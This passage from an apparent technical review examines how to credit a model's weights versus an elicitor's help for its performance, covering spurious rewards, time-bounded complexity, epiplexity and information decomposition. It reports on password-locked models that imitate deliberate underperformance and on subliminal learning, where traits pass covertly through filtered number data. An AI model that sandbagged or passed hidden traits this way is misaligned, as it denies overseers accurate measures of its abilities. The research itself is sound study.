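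When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, which made many mistakes, the locked models ended up more accurate than Llama 7B but less accurate than they were with the password. The demonstrations did not contain the correct answers that put them ahead of Llama 7B. In two of the four tasks, even a few samples of the weak model's own poor answers raised accuracy slightly. Greenblatt and colleagues call this effect spurious and could eliminate it in only one task.

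Reinforcement learning also recovered the skill, provided the locked model sometimes succeeded. It failed when the researchers locked a model so that it produced random tokens without the password, because there were no successes to reward.

These results show how well fine-tuning finds a capability that the researchers deliberately hid, which may be easier to find than one hidden for other reasons. A password is a simple condition, and the models had received extra training in the locked skills, which may have kept those skills easy to recover. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models to be locked from the start, instead of locking them afterwards, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform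 because of goals they acquired in training or their reasoning about the test.

### Demonstrations with random labels

An elicitor can also supply examples from the tested task but remove the information from their labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues prompted language models with examples that had random labels, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Across many classification and multiple-choice tasks, accuracy was only slightly lower than with correct labels and still clearly higher than with no examples.

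Random labels contain no information about which reviews are positive, so the models must already have been able to tell positive reviews from negative ones. But the prompts still conveyed the set of possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout of an answer. Min and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they removed these features, and concluded that these were what mattered.

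Later work qualified the conclusion that correct labels hardly matter. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Yoo et al., 2022) found that the importance of correct labels varied greatly with the task and set-up. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed the labels instead of randomising them. Small models largely ignored the reversal and went on calling good reviews positive, while the largest models tended to follow it. Large models can therefore learn from the labels in a prompt, even on tasks they could perform without those labels.

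The original finding still holds for what the models had without the labels, but it doesn't show that a model given correct labels makes no use of them. The experiments on excess description length used shuffled answers for a different purpose, to test the measure rather than whether the model could still do the task.

### Rewards from a coin toss

Reinforcement learning allows a more extreme version of the same experiment, in which a coin toss decides whether each attempt earns a reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training. Random rewards raised its score by 21.4 percentage points, while rewards based on the right answers raised it by 29.1.

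The rewards can't have taught the model any mathematics, but the way it worked through problems changed during training. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote Python code in its working, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Before training, it was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without.

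If the improvement came from a change of habit, a suitable prompt should produce a similar improvement. Shao and colleagues found that it did when they made the model start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." In a separate post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they reported that putting meaningless placeholder text around the question also helped.

| Change to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
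|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | 29.1 |
| Rewards for matching selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random rewards | 21.4 |
| Rewards for putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |
| Prompt: start with Python | 15.0 |
| Prompt: placeholder text | 19.4 |

A prompt that contained no mathematics could therefore produce most of the gain from random rewards. This is good evidence that the model could already solve the problems. It also suggests that 49.4% was a poor measure of the model's ability before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make that criticism of several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, by comparing the papers' reported scores with official releases and standardised tests. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that leaving out the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a question, greatly improved the untrained model.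 They concluded that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template. The same doubt applies to Morris and colleagues' 13-number adapter.

### How noise can have a direction

Random rewards should push a model in no particular direction on average, which makes a steady improvement surprising. Shao and colleagues attribute it to how GRPO, the training method, stops reinforcing a change once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value in one round, typically by more than 20%.

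Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect of this limit, known as clipping, with a token that has a probability of 85%. Its lower limit is 68% and its upper limit is 102%, which it can never reach. Under random rewards, clipping tends to push a token's probability back up when it falls below the lower limit and back down when it rises above the upper one, so the 85% token can only be pushed up. A token at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, so it can be pushed either way. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write, whether or not it is correct.

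When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though individual runs still rose or fell by chance. This supports their explanation for this model, but *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that explanation. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the paper argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and that stronger models benefit because fewer of their randomly rewarded attempts are wrong.

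### Remembered answers and other models

The gains mostly did not appear in other model families. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included MATH-500, and tested this by giving models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

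Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, using long expressions with fractions, squares and cubes. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems, while random rewards gave at best small and unstable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a mechanism consistent with these results, in which training with uninformative rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

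The completions are strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500. The new problems are weaker evidence that memory explains the whole gain, because they differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. Their answers have ten or more digits, so the model has to calculate exactly, and choosing a better approach may not help much. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, are a fairer comparison. There, rewards that ignored the right answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

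Contamination doesn't change how much information the elicitor supplied, because random rewards contain no answers, but it may mean the model deserves credit only for remembering MATH-500. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their summary to warn that random rewards can produce gains on Qwen "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Random rewards on fresh problems

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found large gains on newly generated word problems. They used OLMo-2 7B, whose developers have published copies of the model from many stages of its training. They also proved what the design assumes. If a reward R is a coin toss independent of everything else, C is whether the attempt was correct, X is the problem and H is the history of training so far, then

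I(R; C | H, X) = 0.

In other words, the reward contains no information about correctness.

The effect of training depended on the model's stage of development. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of the main stage of pretraining, correct rewards raised the score from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added 4.3. Soon after the developers switched to more carefully chosen data, random rewards raised the score from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points.

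Four of the eight runs behind that average accounted for the gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve copies from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three. Mao and colleagues' proof also requires that the right answers not influence any training decision, including which run to keep. Someone who picks the best of eight runs by test score supplies up to 3 bits about what works, so the averages are better evidence than the best runs.

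Another of their experiments held the supplied information constant and changed the model. Two copies of OLMo-2, one from just before the switch in data and one from just after, trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards. On attempts written by the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later copy gained 4.5. On attempts written by the later copy, the earlier copy gained 2.9 and the later copy gained 13.7. Since both copies trained on the same material, the differences between their gains must come from their weights.

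The prompt still supplied some information. Mao and colleagues replaced the text of every training problem with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. The instruction contains no arithmetic, but it describes the format of a good answer, and the gain may come from the model using that format more reliably. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned a better way of choosing its words. If so, the score before training understated what the model could do, as it did with Qwen.

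### Skills that can't be divided

The cleanest of these designs need a task with separable parts. Facts such as years and birthdays can be split between the elicitation data and the test because knowing one doesn't help with another. Multiplication problems can't be split this way because a worked solution to 47 × 36 also shows the method for 58 × 29, so success on the second problem doesn't establish whether the model already knew the method. Deeb and Roger say their test does not cover skills such as programming for this reason.

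The experimenter can instead train the model on a neighbouring skill, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with mathematics and programming. The examiner could give the second model in the multiplication test a hundred solved subtractions, which would teach it to answer in bare digits without showing it how to multiply. If it then scored 95 on the multiplication problems, the method must have been in its weights. If it still scored zero, it might lack the method, or subtraction might be too different from multiplication to elicit it. Practice with digits could also make a half-learned method more reliable, so the examiner should give the same subtractions to a model known to be unable to multiply and check that it doesn't improve.

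## Information that is present but costly to use

An examiner who tells a model that 47 × 36 = 1692 saves it a calculation but, in one sense, supplies no information. The question already determines the answer, so the answer has a surprisal of 0 bits for anyone who can calculate instantly. Models and people have to do the calculation, so a measure that ignores this work can greatly understate the help when the calculation is long.

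Factoring is an extreme case. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the two prime factors of a 270-digit number, which he found with Claude's help. The number comes from a set of challenges for RSA, an encryption method that relies on factoring being hard. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year. Anyone can check a factor with a single division.

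Suppose an elicitor asks a model for the smaller factor of a number that takes 30 GPU-years to factor, and includes the answer in the prompt. The number determines its factors, so the elicitor has added no information in Shannon's sense, but the prompt has replaced that work.

Suppose the elicitor writes only "try every whole number from 2 upwards until one divides it". A line of Python that does this takes 36 characters, or 288 bits, which is less than the 448 bits needed to write down the factor. But the program would have to try about 6 × 10¹³⁴ numbers. At a billion billion divisions per second, that would take 2 × 10¹⁰⁹ years.

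Vergara-Browne and colleagues define task complexity without limiting running time, so this line counts as a program that solves the task. C(T) for factoring is therefore at most a few hundred bits, and a model that could factor huge numbers in seconds would get almost no credit. The same is true of any task whose answers a short program can check. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) points out that one could prove a theorem by trying every possible proof until one passed the check, without studying mathematics. This undermines the proposal to judge the release of a model by I(T; θ), the information its weights contain about a dangerous task. That quantity can't exceed C(T), so a model that was very good at finding passwords would look harmless.

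### Why calculation seems to add nothing

The data-processing inequality says that calculation can't create information. If somebody calculates Z from X, with no other source of information about W, then

I(Z; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Anyone who has X can do the same calculation, so whatever Z reveals about W was already available from X. The theorem is correct and still limits what rewards can convey, but it counts information as available even if extracting it would take longer than the age of the universe.

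*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages. A spy with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so the encrypted and decrypted texts contain the same information about the sender's plans. In practice, the spy learns the plans only from the decrypted text.

Learning can also consist mostly of calculation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess without seeing any human games. The rules of chess and the training program are both short, so the finished network contains very little information by Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures. But its weights take up megabytes, and someone with only the rules would need thousands of hours of processor time to reproduce them. A count of the bits an elicitor supplies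 can therefore be small even when producing what was supplied took a great deal of computation.

### Putting a price on running time

One remedy is to consider only programs that finish within a time limit. The time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that reads y and prints x within t steps. According to *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), Kolmogorov mentioned this idea in his first paper on the subject.

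Without a time limit, the complexity of the factor given the 270-digit number is at most 288 bits. A one-hour limit rules out trying every divisor. The obvious alternative is to store the factor and print it, which takes 448 bits plus perhaps 100 for the instruction. If an elicitor states the factor, it now counts as information supplied by the elicitor.

Leonid Levin's version has no fixed limit and adds a charge for time. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it as

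Kt(x) = min { len(P) + log₂ t : P prints x within t steps },

with the logarithm rounded up. The reason for using a logarithm is that someone who doesn't know the right program can search for it, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try. As Achille and Soatto explain, Levin and Ray Solomonoff showed that a universal search can solve a checkable problem in at most 2^len(A) × T steps, where A is the best program for the problem and T is its running time. The logarithm of that bound is len(A) + log₂ T, the same sum as in Levin's measure.

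The table applies this to factoring with a program that can read the numbers it must factor. It counts each division as one step and assumes that fast factoring software takes 100,000 bits. *New RSA number factored* estimates that factoring a slightly smaller number takes about 2⁷⁴ operations, so the table uses 2⁷⁵.

| Program | Levin total for one number (bits) | Levin total for a thousand numbers (bits) |
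|---|---|---|
| Try every divisor | 736 | 746 |
| Print the stored factors | 557 | about 448,000 |
| Run fast factoring software | 100,075 | 100,085 |

By Levin's measure, printing the answer scores lowest for one number, which makes sense. For a thousand numbers, trying every divisor scores lowest by far, although it would take 10¹¹² years. The measure counts only the logarithm of running time, which gives time too little weight for assigning credit. Thirty GPU-years add only 30 bits more than one GPU-second, and 30 bits is less than four characters of text. A fixed time limit suits the crediting rule better.

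The logarithm is still useful for interpreting what a model has learned. Achille and Soatto prove that the greatest speed-up a universal solver can gain from training data D, when it looks for a solution h, satisfies

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D),

where I(h : D) is the information that the data and the solution share, measured by program length. Twenty shared bits can make the search at most about a million times faster. If a task has a checker and time is unlimited, the solver can succeed without any help, so all that the model and the elicitor contribute is speed. Selection bits work in the same way: 10 bits of selection replace about a thousand attempts.

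### What a limited predictor can use

Xu and colleagues start by naming a class V of permitted predictors, such as all small networks of a certain design. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in the class can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictor doesn't see X. The usable information is the difference,

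I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Suppose X is a pair of fair coin tosses and Y is whether they match. The two tosses determine Y, so X contains 1 bit of Shannon information about Y. Now let V contain only predictors that can look at just one of the tosses. Knowing one toss doesn't help predict whether the two match, so the best such predictor still gives each answer 50%, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If an elicitor replaces the two tosses with the word "match" or "differ", the usable information rises to 1 bit, because a predictor in V can now answer correctly every time, even though the elicitor has only processed X.

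Usable information also depends on direction, unlike Shannon's mutual information, which is the same both ways. If V contains only quick programs, two primes provide usable information about their product, but the product provides almost none about the primes. Usable information measured on a single example can be negative, which is a sensible score for a misleading hint. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that this happens when the predictor would have done better to ignore the input.

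Finzi and colleagues object that V-entropy limits only the time a predictor takes to run and ignores the time it takes to find one. In the factoring puzzle, any class that includes all fast programs of up to a thousand bits includes one that prints the factor Weis found, so by this definition the factor was perfectly predictable before anyone knew it. The measure works only for a wide range of questions, and even then the best predictor in the class may be one nobody could train.

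### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that charges for the predictor as well. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

len(P) + average of log₂ 1/P(X).

This is Rissanen's description length with a time limit. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure an observer can learn within that limit. The other term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer.

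If a generator expands a random 128-bit key into a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 128 bits. But if the generator is secure, no practical program can distinguish the output from coin tosses, so the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. The epiplexity is close to a small constant because there is no structure such a program could learn.

In their main demonstration, Finzi and colleagues used rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so stating one takes 8 bits. The researchers applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. With rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was high and there was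 almost no epiplexity. With rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high. The three programs are equally long and equally fast, so neither length nor running time can explain why the models learned so much more from one of them.

The researchers estimated epiplexity by measuring the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. Excess description length (EDL) uses nearly the same area, so it already reflects what a real learner can extract. Suppose Alice's labels were the factors of 270-digit numbers. Bob's questions would determine every label, but Alice would still have to send 448 bits for each one. His model would presumably get no better at factoring, so the EDL would be about zero, as it is for coin tosses.

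Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. They also tried a more rigorous method, in which one network teaches another. This method usually gave values several times smaller but ranked datasets similarly.

They also suggested that data with more epiplexity should prepare a model better for unfamiliar tasks. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, called this largely untested and trained a small model on each of five kinds of text. Epiplexity correlated strongly with average scores on other tasks (r = 0.88), but the correlation is based on only five data points, and two of the researchers had also worked on the original paper. When they used epiplexity to choose training data for a model with 1.3 billion weights, its average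 score was 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best existing method and 42.2% for no selection. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) argues that epiplexity describes how much structure an observer could extract in principle and leaves out the resources irreversibly used up in learning it.

A more immediate problem for the crediting rule is that epiplexity doesn't distinguish information about multiplication from other information. Finzi and colleagues also define a version that takes an existing model as given, which is closer to what the rule needs, but they leave its use to later work.

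### The same moves in another format

Reformatting a question is also a calculation, usually a trivial one, but it can make a large difference to a model's performance. In 2024, Chapman tested this with chess and GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The post, *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, compared giving the model all the moves so far in a single block of standard notation with presenting them as a conversation in which the user and the model took turns to move.

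Before fine-tuning, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%, even among prompts that nearly always produced valid notation. Chapman then fine-tuned the model separately with each prompt. This largely removed the differences due to instruction wording, but the models trained on conversations still made more illegal moves than those trained on single blocks. A short script can convert either format into the other, so both contain the same information about the game. An examiner who had tried only the conversation format would have underestimated the model's ability, and choosing between the two formats takes one bit.

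A reader of the post objected that more fine-tuning might have closed the gap, and that the effect might be specific to GPT-3.5, which had probably seen an enormous amount of chess in standard notation. Both objections are fair. The experiment shows that one training procedure failed to bring out an ability, but it provides little evidence about how much training would have been enough.

Later tests suggest that the effect isn't limited to that model. The blogger Dynomight got much better chess from GPT-4o by having it repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next one, although the repetition added no information about the game. Chapman also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to label 256 tweets as positive or negative, using different pairs of words or digits as the labels. Models trained with any of the pairs could do the same task in French. But only those trained with natural pairs, such as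 "Positive" and "Negative", ever succeeded when told to give the opposite of their evaluation. Those trained to write "Horizontal" and "Vertical" did not, although their labels contained the same information about the tweets.

Finzi and colleagues found that the order of information matters in training from scratch. They trained models on records of chess games that gave either the moves and then the final board, or the board and then the moves. Working out the moves from the final board is much harder than the reverse, and the board-first models had a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, they matched the others at solving chess puzzles and were considerably more accurate at judging which side was ahead. The researchers think the harder order forced the models to understand positions better. Another possibility is that board-first training gave them more practice at drawing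 conclusions from a written board, which they need to do to judge who is ahead.

### What a bounded rule has to fix in advance

Before applying the crediting rule to limited learners, an elicitor should describe who receives the help, including the model, its tools and the format in which questions arrive. *Video-Index* (2026), a benchmark for video understanding, specifies a series of observers to test whether models can take shortcuts. It begins with an observer that is given only the answer choices and finds the first that scores nearly as well as the reference. An elicitor's report could likewise state that the receiver is, for example, a particular model with a Python interpreter and no internet access.

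The receiver also needs a time limit. If C_t is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score within t steps per question, the model's share becomes

1 − C_t(T|θ)/C_t(T).

A tighter time limit can rule out programs, so the shortest program that uses the model and the shortest one that doesn't can only stay the same length or get longer, and the model's share can rise or fall. In an invented example, suppose a 20,000-bit program can prove any theorem in a test by trying every proof, and no shorter program can do so with or without the model. With unlimited time, the model's share is zero. With an hour per theorem, suppose the shortest program takes 5,000,000 bits without the model and 50,000 with it. The model's share is then 99%. The limit has to leave enough time to run the model, which takes roughly two operations per weight for each token.

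Finally, a short program can require a lot of computation. For SmolLM3, a program that stored the compressed fine-tuning data was far shorter than one that stored the fine-tuned weights, but its receiver has to do the training. Finzi and colleagues use the rule of thumb that training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model. One pass through the 395,000 examples would therefore take as much computation as answering about 1.2 million questions of similar length. That is reasonable for a company with millions of questions, but far too much for someone who has only one. If the receiver can't do the training, the data program no longer qualifies, and the elicitor has to supply finished weights or a smaller update that works without training.

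It therefore makes sense to set separate limits for preparation and for answering each question, and to report the elicitor's computation alongside the bits. Morris and colleagues' adapter would then be reported as 208 bits found with 90,000 attempts. Someone who had the problems and the marking program, but not the 13 numbers, would have to repeat those attempts.

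## Dividing the credit when both sides are needed

The model's share is a fraction of a total, so calculating it means assuming that every bit a task requires comes from either the model or the elicitor. But some information is available only when the two are combined. The simplest example is a cipher called the one-time pad.

### A message that neither side holds

Suppose the message is 1011, one of sixteen equally likely four-bit messages. Four coin tosses give a key, say 0110, and flipping each digit of the message where the key has a 1 gives 1101. A developer stores 1101 in a model's weights, and an elicitor later puts 0110 in the prompt. The model can then flip the digits back and print the message.

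Someone with only the weights learns nothing about the message, because each of the sixteen messages would produce 1101 under exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely. The key alone also reveals nothing about the message, because it records four coin tosses, but the weights and the key together give all four bits.

Let M be the message, W the scrambled version in the weights and K the key. The chain rule of information theory breaks down the total in two ways:

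I(M; W, K) = I(M; W) + I(M; K | W)

I(M; W, K) = I(M; K) + I(M; W | K).

In each line, the first term on the right is the information one source gives by itself, and the second is what the other source adds for someone who already has the first source. For the one-time pad, both lines come to 4 = 0 + 4, so whichever source we count second gets all the credit.

Now suppose the weights and the prompt both contain the plain message, 1011. Both lines come to 4 = 4 + 0, so whichever source we count first gets all the credit.

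### Counting the model first

The formula C(T) − C(T|θ) gives the information the weights contain about a task. It counts the model's contribution first and assigns the remainder to the elicitor. Excess description length does the same, because Alice sends only what the model can't already predict. This order suits the crediting rule when the model and the elicitor both have the same fact, because the model should get the credit for a fact the elicitor didn't need to put in the prompt.

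The one-time pad is a harder case. Suppose the task is to print a random million-bit message, and the weights contain the message encrypted with the pad. A program that uses the weights must include the million-bit key, so it is no shorter than a program that contains the message itself. C(T|θ) is therefore about equal to C(T), and the model's share is zero. This is the right answer for users who would have to supply the key, since they could as easily supply the message. But for someone who already has the key, the weights save a million bits.

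Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose using C(T) − C(T|θ) when deciding whether to release a model. By that measure, these weights contain no information about the message, yet anyone with the key could use them to read it. So the developer would have to compare C(T|K) with C(T|θ, K) for any K that users might already have.

The order matters less when the help is short. In either order, the elicitor's credit is between zero and the number of bits supplied, so changing the order can shift at most that many bits. In the earlier invented example, model A needed 20,000 bits of help, so counting the elicitor first could raise the model's share from 99% to at most 100%. Model B needed 1,500,000 bits, so its share could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. Ordinary encryption is more like model A, because a 128-bit key can unscramble a message of a million bits.

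### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed dividing the total into four parts instead of two: information unique to one source, information unique to the other, redundant information, which is available from either source, and synergistic information, which is available only from both together. All four bits of the one-time pad are synergistic, and those of the duplicated message are redundant.

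For a model and a prompt, the parts must satisfy

I(M; W) = unique to W + redundant

I(M; K) = unique to K + redundant

I(M; W, K) = unique to W + unique to K + redundant + synergistic.

That gives three equations for four unknowns, so one of the parts needs its own definition. *Shared Information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2012) points out that the properties Williams and Beer require of redundancy determine the structure of the decomposition but not the values of its parts.

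Williams and Beer's own measure of redundancy finds how much information each source gives about each possible answer, keeps the smaller amount for each answer, and averages these amounts. This can count information as redundant even when the sources have nothing in common. Suppose an answer consists of a letter, A or B, and a digit, 1 or 2, and all four combinations are equally likely. The weights contain only the letter and the prompt contains only the digit. Each source raises the probability of the right answer from 1/4 to 1/2, which is one bit, so the formula finds one bit of redundant information, one bit of synergistic information and no unique information. This happens because the formula compares only the amounts of information and ignores their content.

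Other researchers have proposed many alternatives, but some reasonable requirements conflict. Suppose the weights and the prompt are independent, and the answer is yes only if both indicate yes. When both indicate no, either one settles the answer, which looks like redundancy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) includes a proof that a measure can't count this as redundancy if it also meets three conditions: it is never negative, it gives no redundancy between the letter and the digit, and it never gives more redundancy about something calculated from an answer than about the answer itself.

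Credit is harder to divide among more contributors. According to *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025), when there are three sources, such as a model, a prompt and an expert who chooses among attempts, the parts can add up to more than the total information.

The framework is also difficult to apply in practice. Mutual information is an average over possible messages, weights and prompts, but an examiner usually has one model and one prompt. The examiner would have to specify which other weights and prompts were possible, and how likely each was. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) applies the framework to models after unlearning, but acknowledges that redundancy has been difficult to define and compute.

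### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. With two contributors, the model's credit is

½ [I(M; W) + I(M; W | K)].

*A Measure of Synergy in Coalitions* (2014) explains that this is the only division that meets a few fairness conditions. One is that interchangeable contributors get equal credit. In the one-time pad, the scrambled message and the key are interchangeable, so each gets two bits. But each source also gets two bits when both contain the same message.

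The table lists the credit in bits, first for the weights and then for the prompt. The task in the last row requires a four-bit fact found in both the weights and the prompt, and a separate four-bit message encrypted with a one-time pad.

| What the two sources contain | Weights first | Prompt first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled message and key | 0 and 4 | 4 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| The same fact | 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
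| Both of the above | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |

In the last row the order makes no difference, although none of the eight bits belongs to one side alone. The two orders differ by the redundancy minus the synergy, and here those are equal. So getting the same answer from both orders doesn't show that the credit divides cleanly.

*Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) expresses the Shapley value as a source's unique information plus half the redundancy and half the synergy, and calls this value insufficient for studying how sources interact. Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019), in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*, use similar reasoning to divide information among both single sources and combinations of sources. Their decomposition has a term for synergy but none for redundancy.

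The Shapley value also depends on how many contributors we count. If the secret is split between two people, each holding a random key, and the model must apply the two keys one after the other, the model's share falls from a half to a third, although its weights are just as necessary as before. Counting the model first is more informative for estimating what a user would still have to supply. When the help is long, it makes sense to also report the result of counting the elicitor first.

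### The same data for different students

Training data can also depend on the weights for its effect, much as a key depends on the scrambled message. Cloud and colleagues found an example in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter tells a teacher model that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of random numbers. The experimenter then removes any reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tunes a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" much more often than before.

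Cloud and colleagues found that this worked mainly when the teacher and student started from the same model. They also proved that if the two start with identical weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher on average.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model. The Qwen student gave the cat as its answer 57–80% of the time, depending on the training settings, while the Llama student did so only a few per cent of the time. A count based on the sequences alone could not give both results.

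Skills can transfer in this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters in a text, raising its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. They had it answer 11,000 general questions, removed anything related to counting letters or spelling, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. The copy's accuracy rose to 44.1%. When the original model wrote the answers instead, accuracy was 26.6%. A different training set-up raised the copy's accuracy to 59.8%.

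A Nemotron student gained nothing from answers written by the Qwen teacher, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for a control. Yet it could learn the task, since direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a skill that no model could have learned in pretraining, predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The student achieved this only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. When it trained only on the words the teacher chose, it learned the answer format but nothing useful about the network.

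These results affect experiments that keep the answers out of the elicitation data. A solved subtraction normally contains no information about how to multiply, but it might if the solution was written by a copy of the tested model that can multiply. The examiner can use solutions written by people instead, or check for this effect as Dubiński and colleagues did, by comparing the copy's solutions with solutions from the untrained model.

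### How much has to match

A shared starting point helps a student pick up its teacher's preference but isn't essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small Pythia models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the two differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% of students did so, and the median gain was 0.8 points. In a different kind of distillation, where the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

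Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from different stages of pretraining. They modeled the amount transferred as one number for the teacher multiplied by another for the student, with a correction for how close the two stages were, and this explained about 95–98% of the variation. If the transfer is a product, doubling either number doubles it, and there is no natural way to say how much of it is due to each.

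Meaningless features of the weights can serve as the shared code. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy model as both teacher and student made the transfer substantially stronger. The system prompt, a standing instruction that accompanies the question, can also matter. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student with its usual system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt but only 12.9% without it, not far above the original rate of 8.9%.

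In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) tried to measure the bits involved, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The student network was trained only on images of random noise, learning to match three spare outputs of its teacher that had no assigned meaning. It then recognised 64.3% of real digits. When it had to match the average of five teachers with different starting weights, its accuracy fell to 19.8%. The spare outputs contained about 1.84 bits of information about the digit in both cases. But Chauhan and Shah measured those bits on real digits, while the student was trained on the outputs for noise, so the bits it received during training may have differed.

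Transfer doesn't require a teacher. In a preliminary study, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used numbers from an ordinary random number generator. They calculated how training on each number would affect a small Llama model's preference for elephants, then trained the model without the 27% that would reduce it most. The model's rate of naming the elephant rose from 17% to 80%. Leaving out a random 27% had almost no effect.

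The elicitor supplies information only by choosing which numbers to skip. There were up to 200,000 numbers, so a plain record of that choice could take about 168,000 bits. But someone with the same numbers, model and scoring program could recreate the choice from the animal's name, which takes about 4 bits if the animal is one of the 17 that Long and Paulo tested. The best numbers to skip differed between models, so someone who had only a different model would probably need the long record.

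### Codes agreed in advance

Researchers who study teaching mathematically have long worried that a teacher and learner could cheat by using a hidden code. They measure how hard a set of rules is to teach by how many examples a teacher needs to identify any one of them. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) describes a code in which the teacher and learner number all the rules and all the possible examples beforehand. The teacher then shows the fifth example to mean the fifth rule, so one example is always enough for any set of rules.

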